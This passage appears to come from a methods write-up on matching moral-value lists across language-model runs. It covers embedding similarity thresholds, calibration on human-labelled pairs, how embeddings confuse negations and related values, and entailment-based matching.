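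This score changes smoothly with similarity, whereas with a threshold of 0.6, a shift from 0.59 to 0.61 can create a new match. But it penalizes short lists only slightly. If Run B had named only "truthfulness", the distance would rise only from 0.30 to 0.34, although three of Run A's four values would have no real counterpart. One-to-one F1 at a threshold of 0.6 would fall from 0.75 to 0.40. Unrelated items also lower the distance. The pairs off the diagonal in the table have an average similarity of 0.37, so even lists with nothing in common would have a distance well below 1.

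Averages of this kind are hard to compare between studies. In *Auto-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed the same two-way average, using similarity instead of distance, on the heart-condition focus groups that Raza and colleagues studied. They report values between 0.11 and 0.13, which are surprisingly low for nearest matches that included pairs as close as "Receiving support from others" and "Finding Strength in Family and Community Support".

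A year later, *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, reported 0.487 on those focus groups, with new themes and another embedding model. This score averaged each generated theme's similarity to its nearest human theme, so a human theme that the software missed didn't lower it. Some human themes also counted more than once, since the eight generated themes had only six different nearest matches.

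Zhao and colleagues combine nearest matches with a threshold. A pair scores its similarity as partial credit if that similarity is above the threshold, and zero if it is below. They also mark each value's polarity, meaning whether a post advances or violates it, and give no credit when the polarities are opposite. A study of dilemmas could use its polarity column in the same way.

But the resulting scores don't separate models well. Of the 13 existing models tested, 12 scored between 0.85 and 0.97. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.95, higher than GPT-4o's 0.92, even though it agreed much less with the human-checked labels on the framework's six main values (0.24 against 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The two measures cover different levels of the framework, which could explain some of the difference, but a gap that large suggests the partial credit is too generous.

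### Pairing two lists or clustering all of them

Pairing compares two runs at a time, so the matches may be inconsistent across three or more runs. Suppose "transparency" in Run C has a similarity of 0.72 with "honesty" in Run A and 0.71 with "accountability" in Run B, but "honesty" and "accountability" have a similarity of only 0.55. At a threshold of 0.7, "transparency" matches both of the other items, but they don't match each other. It is then unclear whether two or three runs name honesty.

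Clustering avoids this by sorting the items from all runs into groups at once. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025) had three models each analyze one interview about art therapy six times. They grouped themes whose similarity was above 0.70 and kept the groups that appeared in at least half of a model's runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had six such groups. Two of them appeared in five runs, and none appeared in all six.

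The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91 between Gemini's runs, based on which themes were present. That figure can't come from these groups, because if a theme is missing from at least one of six runs, at least 5 of the 15 pairs of runs disagree about it. Raw agreement on such themes therefore can't exceed 67%, and kappa can't exceed raw agreement. The group counts are more informative.

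#### Chains of near neighbors

Clustering software that joins every pair above the threshold creates the same kind of chain as LOGOS does with equivalent codes, so "transparency" would link "honesty" to "accountability" here too. The geometry permits even worse cases. If two items each have a similarity of t with a third, their similarity with each other can be as low as 2t² − 1:

| Similarity of each item to the shared neighbor | Lowest possible similarity to each other |
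|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 |

Longer chains can group items that are even further apart in meaning. Chains also make the score for two runs depend on which other runs are in the study. At a threshold of 0.7, Runs A and B on their own share two of six values, a Jaccard index of 0.33. Adding Run C would link "truthfulness" and "accountability" through "transparency", putting them in one group. Runs A and B would then share two of five groups (0.40), although neither list had changed.

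*Complete linkage*, a stricter rule, merges two groups only if every pair of items across them passes the threshold. This prevents chains but may split groups that belong together, and a borderline item can end up in either of two groups. Pairing is therefore better for measuring how much two runs overlap, while clustering is better for counting how often a value appears across many runs, as long as someone reads the largest groups to check for chains.

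### Setting the threshold

A similarity threshold from one study can be badly wrong in another that uses a different embedding model, because models' scores fall in different ranges. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. People had rated 73% of the first model's accepted pairs as similar, but only 29% of the second's.

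Tacheny then used 5,749 other rated pairs to fit a curve for each model that converts its similarities to the human scale. At a converted score of 0.8, 79% to 86% of accepted pairs were truly similar across the six models. However, the converted scores didn't match human ratings on two datasets whose raters followed different instructions. A curve fitted to general sentences therefore can't replace human judgments about moral values.

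Few recent studies set their thresholds from human judgments. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) did so to compare extracted research hypotheses with human annotations, and *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) did so to compare questions about who did what in a sentence.

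| Study | Embedding model | Threshold | How the study set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | sentence-T5-xxl | 0.82 | sensitivity analysis |
| Raza and colleagues | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.62 | sensitivity analysis |
| Raza and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.56 | sensitivity analysis |
| Jain and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.70 | fixed value |
| *VSPO* | Sentence-BERT | 0.70 | fixed value |
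| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.65 | shape of the distribution |
| *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* | Gemini | 0.89 | human-labelled pairs |
| *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* | paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.78 | human-labelled pairs |

Raza and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.56 to match interview themes, while Jain and colleagues used 0.70 with the same embedding model. Differences of that size can greatly change how many themes match. The 2026 study by Yi and colleagues, which also used this model, lists the similarity of 21 generated themes to their nearest human themes. At a threshold of 0.45, 15 of the 21 would match, compared with 9 at 0.50 and 3 at 0.56.

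Methods that don't use human labels have other problems. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.65 because most pairs of their values had similarities around 0.40 and few were above 0.65. But the pairs above that threshold include "Intergenerational Equity" and "Intergenerational Justice" (0.86), which the framework's experts kept separate. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) accepts the top 10% of similarities within each cluster. This works for producing candidates for someone to check, but as a matching rule it would find matches even between lists with nothing in common.

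#### Calibrating on labelled pairs

A more reliable method is to have people label a sample of pairs as the same or different, without seeing the similarity scores, and choose the threshold that best reproduces their labels. Suppose the pilot study takes 200 pairs from 14 of its 20 dilemmas, and people label 60 of them the same. Precision is now the share of accepted pairs that people labeled the same, and recall is the share of the 60 matching pairs that the threshold accepts. The text below the table explains the last column.

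| Threshold | Pairs accepted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 57 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 42 | 38 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight and is higher at a similarity threshold of 0.6 than at 0.7. F0.5, which is 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall), gives more weight to precision and is higher at 0.7. The F1 between the lists from Runs A and B is 0.75 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.50 at 0.7.

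Matching should favor precision when a study aims to show that its runs agree, because false matches would inflate the agreement. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* favored precision by testing every threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and choosing the one with the highest F0.5, which gave a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.70. Recall matters more when the aim is to show that runs differ, since missed matches look like disagreement.

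Even the best threshold may match items poorly. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* reached an F1 of only 0.72 at its chosen threshold. Two phrases can have similar embeddings and still express different moral claims, and no threshold can separate pairs that the embedding model ranks in the wrong order.

#### Testing on held-out dilemmas

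The last step is to apply the chosen threshold, unchanged, to labelled pairs from the six remaining dilemmas. The pairs have to be split by dilemma because phrases such as "patient safety" recur within a dilemma, and the same pair could otherwise appear in both the calibration and test sets. The best threshold can also differ between subjects. In *ASSESS* (2025), which scores the structural similarity of mathematical statements rather than their embeddings, the best threshold was 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.38 on another.

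Suppose people labelled 27 of the held-out pairs as the same, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts 18 pairs, including 15 of those 27. Precision is then 0.83 and recall is 0.56. The researcher should report these figures rather than the 0.90 and 0.63 from the calibration pairs, which are probably too high because the researcher chose the threshold to suit those pairs. If the labelled sample contains a larger share of borderline pairs than the full data, the researcher also has to reweight both figures.

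*VSPO* warns that results can be highly sensitive to the threshold and also reports each question's highest similarity. For lists, it makes sense to repeat the main comparison at slightly higher and lower thresholds. If paraphrased prompts produce disagreement above the noise floor at 0.70 but not at 0.65 or 0.75, the study hasn't shown that wording matters.

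## Where embedding similarity misjudges moral concepts

At a threshold of 0.6, the invented similarities matched "loyalty to colleagues" in Run A with "compassion for the colleague" in Run B. Both phrases concern how the nurse treats her colleague, but she could act from either value without the other. Real embeddings often make this mistake because their similarity scores reflect shared topic more reliably than shared meaning. A higher threshold removes some false matches but can't remove them all when opposites score higher than synonyms.

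### Topic outweighs meaning

An embedding model learns what counts as similar from its training examples, so no single model suits every use (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). A search engine, for instance, needs a model that places a question near pages that might answer it, and a page about concealing errors may well help someone who asks about reporting them. Opposites also share most of their meaning. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) gives the example of "hot" and "cold", which both describe temperature and differ only in direction.

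Suppose an embedding had two numbers, one for the topic and one for the side taken. "Respecting autonomy" might be (3, 1) and "limiting autonomy" (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.80, because the topic number is larger than the side number. If the side numbers were three times as large, the embeddings would be (3, 3) and (3, −3), and the similarity would be 0.

The tests that developers use have a similar emphasis. Many compare a model's similarity scores with people's ratings of sentence pairs. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that the usual rating scale is mainly about topic. Rescaled to 0–1, it gives 0.2 to sentences that share only a topic and 0.6 to sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. It has no separate level for sentences that contradict each other, so a model can do well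 on these tests while placing opposites close together.

Real embeddings rarely store one feature in one number, which makes cosine similarity harder to interpret. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) embedded the same sentences in three ways with each of four older language models. With two of the models, two of the three embeddings had a cosine similarity near zero but did about equally well on a set of 216 language tasks. With a third model, all three embeddings were close together but performed very differently. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of the numbers, which cosine similarity doesn't pick out. This is only indirect evidence about matching, because they compared different embeddings of the same sentence rather than sentences with different meanings.

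*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that cosine similarity distinguished synonyms from antonyms poorly, but small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell them apart. A model can therefore represent the distinction even if it hardly affects the similarity score.

### Opposites and negation

"Reporting the error" and "not reporting the error" differ by one word but are opposite choices for a nurse. Cao used software to negate sentences from pairs that people had rated for similarity, then compared each sentence with its negation and with its original partner. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent (0.96). But eight of nine embedding models scored the first headline as more similar to its negation than to the second headline, and the ninth gave both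 comparisons the same score.

That example is worse than average. On pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, eight general-purpose models scored the real paraphrase as more similar than the negation 77% of the time (range 73% to 84%), compared with 50% for guessing.

The same problem occurs with short phrases. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "evidence of tumour" with "no evidence of tumour" and got similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 from three embedding models. For "history of diabetes" and "no history of diabetes", the similarities were 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. At a threshold of 0.7, five of these six comparisons would count as matches.

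These results don't prove that embeddings ignore negation, because a model that measured only shared words would produce the same pattern. Adding "not" leaves almost every word in place, while a paraphrase replaces many. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone et al., 2025) provides a fairer comparison. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write sentences around 1,200 chosen words and then alter those sentences in several ways. The table gives the average angle between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences, where a larger angle means a lower cosine similarity.

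| Model | Synonym swapped in | Antonym swapped in | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18° | 27° | 43° |
| SimCSE | 9° | 21° | 26° |
| LLaMA 3 | 12° | 17° | 27° |
| LLaMA 2 | 13° | 17° | 26° |
| Mistral | 11° | 15° | 26° |
| OLMo | 14° | 19° | 31° |
| OpenELM | 9° | 10° | 20° |

In every model, replacing one word with an antonym moved the embedding less than a paraphrase did, but more than replacing one word with a synonym. The embeddings therefore reflect the change in meaning, but a change in wording affects them more.

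Frias (2026) separated the two effects more carefully in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. The test used four variants of each of 20 sentences, which either kept or reversed the meaning and shared either many or few words with the original. For nine setups of seven embedding models, Frias measured the probability that a variant with the same meaning scores higher than one with the opposite meaning. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the variant with the opposite meaning always scores higher. With word overlap held constant, the results ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two strongest models reached 0.79 to 0.90 on variants that shared many words with the original.

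Frias then compared reversals that shared many words with paraphrases that shared few. The result was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests and never exceeded 0.04. This second comparison is closer to matching real moral lists, where "respecting autonomy" and "limiting autonomy" share a word while "honesty" and "truthfulness" share none. The balanced test shows that some embeddings contain the distinction between reversals and paraphrases, but a matcher that uses one threshold for every pair would still get many real cases wrong. The figures are rough because each group in the test had only ten pairs, labeled by one person.

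Larger models can do better, though size alone doesn't guarantee it. Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a benchmark that combines negation with antonyms and requires a model to pick the paraphrase from three candidates. The eight general-purpose models averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. An embedding model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 reached 82%, but one built on a Mistral model of the same size scored 59%. Frias's audit, from August 2026, used models that run on local computers, so it doesn't show how well the newest commercial models handle negation.

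#### Weaker duties

Changing "nurses must report errors" to "nurses should report errors" weakens the constraint without reversing it, because "should" leaves room for an exception. Frias tested working software that compares rewritten instructions with the originals and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug". Their similarities ranged from 0.83 to nearly 1.

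The software's embedding model did worse on changes from "must" to "should" and changes of quantity than on negation. On the probability measure above, it scored 0.43 and 0.44 for sentences with an added negation in two sets of texts, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 0 and 0.13 for changes from "must" to "should", and 0.16 and 0.07 for changes of quantity. So a study that records only whether a component favors or opposes something could still merge a strict duty with a recommendation.

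### Different values, same person

"Loyalty to colleagues" and "compassion for the colleague" are related, but they are neither synonyms nor opposites. Standard word benchmarks measure relatedness and similarity separately. SimLex-999 asks people how similar two words are in meaning, so "car" and "automobile" score high but "car" and "road" don't. MEN-3000 asks people how related the words are. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven embedding models on both. Even with the best input format for each, every model correlated more closely with the relatedness ratings (0.71 to 0.86) than with the similarity ratings (0.57 to 0.69). Part of that gap could come from differences between the benchmarks, since raters may agree more about relatedness.

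In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) looked up the 100 nearest neighbors of each of 15 million Turkish terms, using a model they had trained on synonyms. About 1.3 billion of the resulting pairs had a similarity above 0.70. A second model then sorted these pairs into synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category, such as "cat" and "dog". This step kept 520 million pairs and rejected about 60%. Some of the rejected pairs were probably true synonyms that the second model classified with low confidence, but a similarity above 0.70 was still weak evidence that two neighboring terms shared a meaning.

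Ordinary embeddings confuse loyalty with compassion here, as they do "cat" with "dog", because both values are reasons to protect the colleague. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) gives fairness and equality as another example.

#### Words that name the stakeholder

The two phrases also share the word "colleague", which names whom the value concerns rather than the value itself. Frias's results suggest that this shared word raises the similarity score. Similarity rose with the number of shared words even within Frias's high-overlap and low-overlap groups of variants (the median rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.43 in the two tasks).

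We should therefore expect "honesty toward the patient" to score too high against "compassion for the patient", and too low against "truthfulness with those under one's care". If a paraphrased prompt encourages the model to attach a person to every value, the lists from that prompt will have higher similarity scores with each other even if the values are no more similar. A noise floor measured with the original prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because that prompt produces shorter labels.

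### General and specific

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the score for "safety" and "patient safety" can't show which is broader. A high score also doesn't distinguish a broader value from an exact match. If one run lists "patient safety" and another lists "safety" to cover nurses exposed to dangerous drugs, matching the two hides a difference in which stakeholders each list covers.

Kim and colleagues measured how well embeddings reflect such levels. They arranged texts in hierarchies from theories of values and checked whether texts that share a lower branch had more similar embeddings than texts that share only a higher one. Their specially trained embeddings did over 20% better than those from a general-purpose model, which implies that the general-purpose model often got the order wrong.

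### One word, several meanings

If two runs list only the word "fairness" but use it in opposite senses, the embeddings are identical and the similarity is 1. Changing the threshold or using a better embedding model can't correct this.

Context helps embeddings separate the senses of a word. Mahajan and colleagues compared a word's embeddings in different sentences. When the sentences used the word in different senses, the average angle between the embeddings was 46° for SBERT and 56° for LLaMA 3. When the sentences were paraphrases, it was 26° and 39°. The other five models showed the same pattern. Some of the difference must come from topic, since the paraphrases shared a topic and the other sentences didn't. Two uses of "fairness" in one dilemma also share a topic, so they may be harder to separate than Mahajan and colleagues' examples.

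A clustering program that puts each label in just one group can't represent both senses of a word. The Turkish word "yüz" means both "face" and "hundred", and Tosun and colleagues' procedure finally places it with the words for "face". The procedure would likewise put every use of "fairness" in whichever group had more words in common with it.

### Labels without context

Many embedding models learn mainly from sentences, so a single word such as "loyalty" is an unusual input. Ranjan tested the effect of adding short prefixes such as "meaning:" to single words. Without a prefix, similarities from the commercial model voyage-3 had a correlation of −0.07 with human ratings on SimLex-999. With the best prefix, the correlation was 0.59. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Zhao and colleagues used to match values with definitions, the correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.57.

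The benefit of a prefix depends on the model. The much smaller all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.54 on bare words and at best 0.58 with a prefix. On another benchmark, the prefix that worked best for several models lowered this model's correlation from 0.74 to 0.65. Adding just a space before the word raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's correlation on SimLex-999 from 0.29 to 0.50, but lowered that of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large from 0.57 to 0.49. A stray space in one column of a spreadsheet could therefore change which values match.

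### Distant wordings

Embedding similarity can also miss a match. Run B's "accountability" and another run's "owning up to what you did wrong" might express the same value without sharing a word. In Frias's texts, complete rewrites that kept the meaning shared only about 6% of their words with the original, compared with about 72% for natural reversals. Rewriting a sentence moved its embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing it, and moved it further in all 180 comparisons. Frias first took this as evidence that the embeddings were blind to reversals, then withdrew the claim because the comparison didn't separate meaning from wording. The measurements still describe what happens to phrases that people write naturally.

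Missed matches probably affect constraints more than values, because the wording of duties varies more. An embedding matcher could therefore be biased against duties, as exact string matching is, though less so.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

The same similarity means different things in different models. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) used embeddings to find sentences that express a given story motif. For each model, the threshold was the midpoint between the average similarity of correct pairs and that of incorrect ones:

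| Model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| T5 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.73 |
| Gemini | 0.46 |
| Jina | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA | 0.25 |

The T5 threshold would exclude many correct pairs from the NVIDIA model, and the NVIDIA threshold would accept almost any pair from T5. No model had an F1 above 0.65, even with its own threshold. Cao found a similar difference in range. Most models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 for sentence pairs that people considered unrelated, but the E5 models gave 0.6 or higher.

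There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the absolute values. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommendation models. These models predict how much a user will like an item by multiplying each number in the user's embedding by the matching number in the item's and adding the results. Tripling one number in every item's embedding and dividing the matching number in every user's by three leaves the predictions the same. But it changes the similarities between items, just as tripling the second number took the two phrases about autonomy from 0.80 to 0. Some training methods don't fix the scale of these numbers, so the similarities they produce are arbitrary.

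Developers often train text embedding models on cosine similarity itself, which fixes the scale, so this proof doesn't apply to them directly. Later studies of text models point to a less extreme problem. Tacheny's models ranked sentence pairs about equally well, although Nastase and Merlo's results suggest that even the ranking reflects only part of what an embedding contains.

A threshold can also fail within one model. In Frias's balanced test, the best threshold for pairs that share many words differed by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.26) from the best threshold for pairs that share few. Label length has a similar effect, because long labels written to a template share words that short labels don't. A researcher who calibrates on bare labels has to calibrate again if the main study uses labels with definitions.

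A change of language is another reason to recalibrate, because Ranjan's and Cao's tests were all in English and their figures may not hold in other languages. In Tosun and colleagues' comparison of models for classifying word pairs, a model adapted to Turkish reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for a multilingual model with the same architecture. This shows that a general model can miss distinctions in a particular language, though it doesn't test thresholds directly. A study that compares English and Turkish lists needs labeled pairs in each language, and also cross-language pairs if it matches items between the two.

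### What the remedies improve

| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix before each word (Ranjan, Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | correlation with human ratings of similarity | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Re-weighted embeddings (Cao, eight models) | choosing a paraphrase over a negation | 77% | 82% |
| Re-weighting learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples (Cao, eight models) | choosing a paraphrase on SemAntoNeg | 59% | 74% |
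| Training on labeled moral tweets (Park and colleagues) | grouping words from a moral dictionary | 0.56 | 0.71 |

#### Definitions and separate columns

Ranjan tested prefixes, not definitions, so the first row only suggests that definitions would help. But a definition template that always mentions the colleague or the patient would make different values look alike. One solution is to keep the stakeholder in a separate column that the software doesn't embed. "Loyalty: standing by someone because of a shared bond" and "compassion: concern for someone's suffering" then have little wording in common.

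The separate polarity column lets the matcher reject opposites however similar their embeddings are, but only if the extractor records polarity correctly. If the extractor gets 5% of items wrong, independently, it misjudges the relation between two items whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of pairs. That is still much better than the scores for negation above, but the extractor's error rate needs a separate check.

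#### Re-weighting

Cao's method does to real embeddings what tripling the second number did to the invented ones. It starts with sets of three texts: a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a negation of it. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each number in the embedding, so the method can calculate how much each number contributes to the gap between the paraphrase's score and the negation's. It averages these contributions over all the sets and gives more weight to the numbers that help:

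weight of number k = e^(a × vₖ) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all numbers)

Here vₖ is the average contribution of number k, rescaled so that the largest is 1, and a controls how much more weight the helpful numbers get. The embedding model doesn't change, so a researcher can use the weighted version for matching and the original for other tasks. The weighted similarities had correlations with people's general ratings that were about one percentage point lower.

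The gains depend on the examples used to learn the weights. Weights learned from simple negations raised the average on SemAntoNeg only from 59% to 61%, while weights learned from 200 of SemAntoNeg's own examples raised it to 74%. For moral lists, someone would have to write example sets such as "respecting the colleague's wishes", "doing as the colleague asks" and "overriding the colleague's wishes".

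#### Embeddings trained on moral text

Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, trained embeddings on about 35,000 tweets that people had labeled with the ten virtues and vices of moral foundations theory. The training moved tweets with the same labels closer together and moved tweets apart if they had opposite labels, such as care and harm, or labels from different foundations. To test the embeddings, the researchers sorted the words of a separate moral dictionary into ten clusters. They scored each clustering by the share of words whose category was the most common one in their cluster, the measure in the last row of the table. Further training without the labels lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.45, so exposure to moral text alone didn't improve the clustering.

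The trained embeddings separated some related values quite well. The average similarity was 0.58 among dictionary words for care and 0.51 among words for loyalty, compared with 0.37 between the two groups. But the average similarity between words for betrayal and words for subversion was 0.51, nearly as high as the 0.55 among words for betrayal. Shared topics explain at least some of this similarity, because tweets labeled as betrayal or subversion often mentioned "Obama" and "protest".

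Opposites also remained fairly close. In the training tweets, fairness was more similar to cheating (0.35) than to care (0.25) or loyalty (0.29), even though half of the training data pushed opposites apart. The model is old, and moral foundations theory has no category for honesty.

Kim and colleagues' embeddings, HiVES, are more recent and cover Schwartz's values, moral foundations, duties and rights. Seven language models voted on where each text belonged in a hierarchy, and people resolved the difficult cases. Training then pulled together texts that shared a branch and either both supported or both opposed the value. A second stage aligned the four systems with one another. Together, the two stages improved the correlation between similarity and shared labels by over 50% relative to the starting model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, in addition to the gain in ordering described above.

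Those tests give higher scores to embeddings that follow the hierarchies used to label the training data. This is useful for researchers who accept those hierarchies, but a matcher based on HiVES could also group values as the hierarchies do, such as by putting honesty with loyalty, as Schwartz does.

#### A second check

Embedding similarity can be used to select candidate pairs for another model to classify. Tosun and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.92 for antonyms and 0.94 for members of the same category, but only 0.83 for synonyms. Its precision on synonyms was 0.76, so about a quarter of the pairs it classified as synonyms had a different label. A language model wrote 98% of the labels, so these figures mostly measure agreement with that model. They also describe the classifier's output before the last filter removed uncertain and contradictory pairs.

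Frias's results show the risk of judging a remedy by the data used to develop it. A rule that took word overlap into account scored 0.75 on the original texts but only 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session (guessing would score 0.5). The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets of texts. The score of a small model trained to recognize when one sentence follows from another also fell, from 0.83 to 0.53.

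A second check also can't recover matches that the first step missed. If the similarity between "accountability" and "owning up to what you did wrong" falls below the threshold, the pair never reaches the second model. The threshold for candidates should therefore be low.

### A diagnostic set of pairs

Overall accuracy on labeled pairs doesn't show which of these mistakes a matcher makes. A diagnostic set contains pairs chosen to provoke each one. Following Frias, it should vary wording and meaning separately, so each starting phrase needs four partners. Here is an invented example for "telling the hospital about the error":

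| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | informing the hospital about the error | reporting what went wrong to management |
| Opposite meaning | hiding the error from the hospital | keeping quiet to protect a coworker |

The set also needs pairs of broader and narrower values, and distractors that share a topic or stakeholder but name different values. Suppose a researcher writes 60 pairs of each kind, in the same format as the real lists, and tests the two thresholds from the earlier example:

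| Kind | Example | Should match? | Errors at 0.6 | Errors at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True synonyms | honesty / truthfulness | yes | 9 (15%) | 21 (35%) |
| Opposites | respecting autonomy / limiting autonomy | no | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) |
| Parent–child pairs | safety / patient safety | no | 48 (80%) | 33 (55%) |
| Same-topic distractors | loyalty to colleagues / compassion for the colleague | no | 30 (50%) | 12 (20%) |

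Raising the threshold lowers total errors from 141 to 111, but it more than doubles the number of missed synonyms and does little about opposites. A polarity column would help more with opposites. The parent–child row depends on whether a broader value counts as a match for a narrower one, which the researcher has to decide in advance. If it does count, the error rates become 20% and 45%.

Sixty pairs per kind is a reasonable minimum. If 20% of the pairs are errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 32% with 60 pairs, but from about 6% to 51% with 10.

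These rates come from deliberately difficult pairs, so they don't describe a typical list. To estimate how many false matches real lists would produce, the researcher also needs to know how common each kind of pair is, which can be estimated from the hand-labeled sample in the calibration step. Suppose 1,000 real pairs include 300 true synonyms, 4 opposites, 12 parent–child pairs and 50 same-topic distractors, and the rest are too different to match. At a threshold of 0.7, we would expect 195 correct matches and about 20 false ones: 3 from opposites, 7 from parent–child pairs and 10 from distractors. Distractors have the lowest error rate in the table but cause half of the false matches. The three matched opposites still deserve attention, because each match counts a disagreement as agreement.

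Two people should write the pairs independently. The researcher can use one person's pairs to choose the model, label format and threshold, then report the error rates on the other's.

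## Judging pairs with entailment or a language model

The third way to match items is to use a model that takes both phrases as input and outputs whether they mean the same thing. The model can be a small classifier trained for this task or a general language model with written instructions, which researchers usually call a *judge*. Processing the phrases together, rather than separately as an embedding model does, makes it easier to detect that "limiting autonomy" is the opposite of "respecting autonomy". It also takes much more computation, and the verdicts can contradict one another.

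### Two-way entailment

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The nurse told the patient about the error" entails "Someone told the patient about the error", but not the reverse. If two texts entail each other, they mean the same thing.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this rule to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer to a question. They sampled several answers, grouped those that entailed each other, and calculated the entropy of the groups, which they call *semantic entropy*. It is 0 when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers spread over more meanings. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but the semantic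 entropy is 0.33 because the first two count as one.

To compare two answers, Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each and give both to a classifier, which labels the relation as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They then swap the answers and repeat, and count the answers as equivalent only if both labels are entailment. The question is needed because an answer like "Paris." makes no claim on its own, so it can't entail a sentence. When they labeled 300 answers by hand, the method was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

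Later tests found both missed matches and false ones. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, paired short correct answers, such as "It is Paris.", with much longer ones that stated the same fact. Entailment classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment classifier had merged, and 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

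Embeddings may not do much worse overall. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that two entailment methods and an embedding method each agreed with a person's groupings on 79% to 89% of pairs. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads each answer together with the question, and it improved results in 120 of 126 tests. But they trained it on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, and moral dilemmas have no established set of correct answers.

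#### Why two-word labels are a poor fit

The word "honesty" can't be true or false, so strictly speaking it can't entail anything. Entailment classifiers have also learned mostly from full sentences. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.27 when they compared a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris." with the bare name "Paris".

The solution is to turn each label into a sentence, using its saved definition and the choice it supports. "Honesty" might become "One reason to report the error is that the nurse should tell the truth." The matcher also needs the dilemma as context. A general language model can follow the same procedure. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to check entailment in each direction separately, includes the original question, and saves the answers for reuse.

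When one value is broader than another, the direction of entailment depends on the sentence template. "The error affects patient safety" entails "The error affects safety", so the narrower value entails the broader one. But "The nurse must protect everyone's safety" entails "The nurse must protect the patient's safety", so the broader value entails the narrower one. Requiring entailment in both directions keeps the two values separate under either template, but a researcher who uses the direction to record which value is broader has to use one template throughout.

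### Merging values cards

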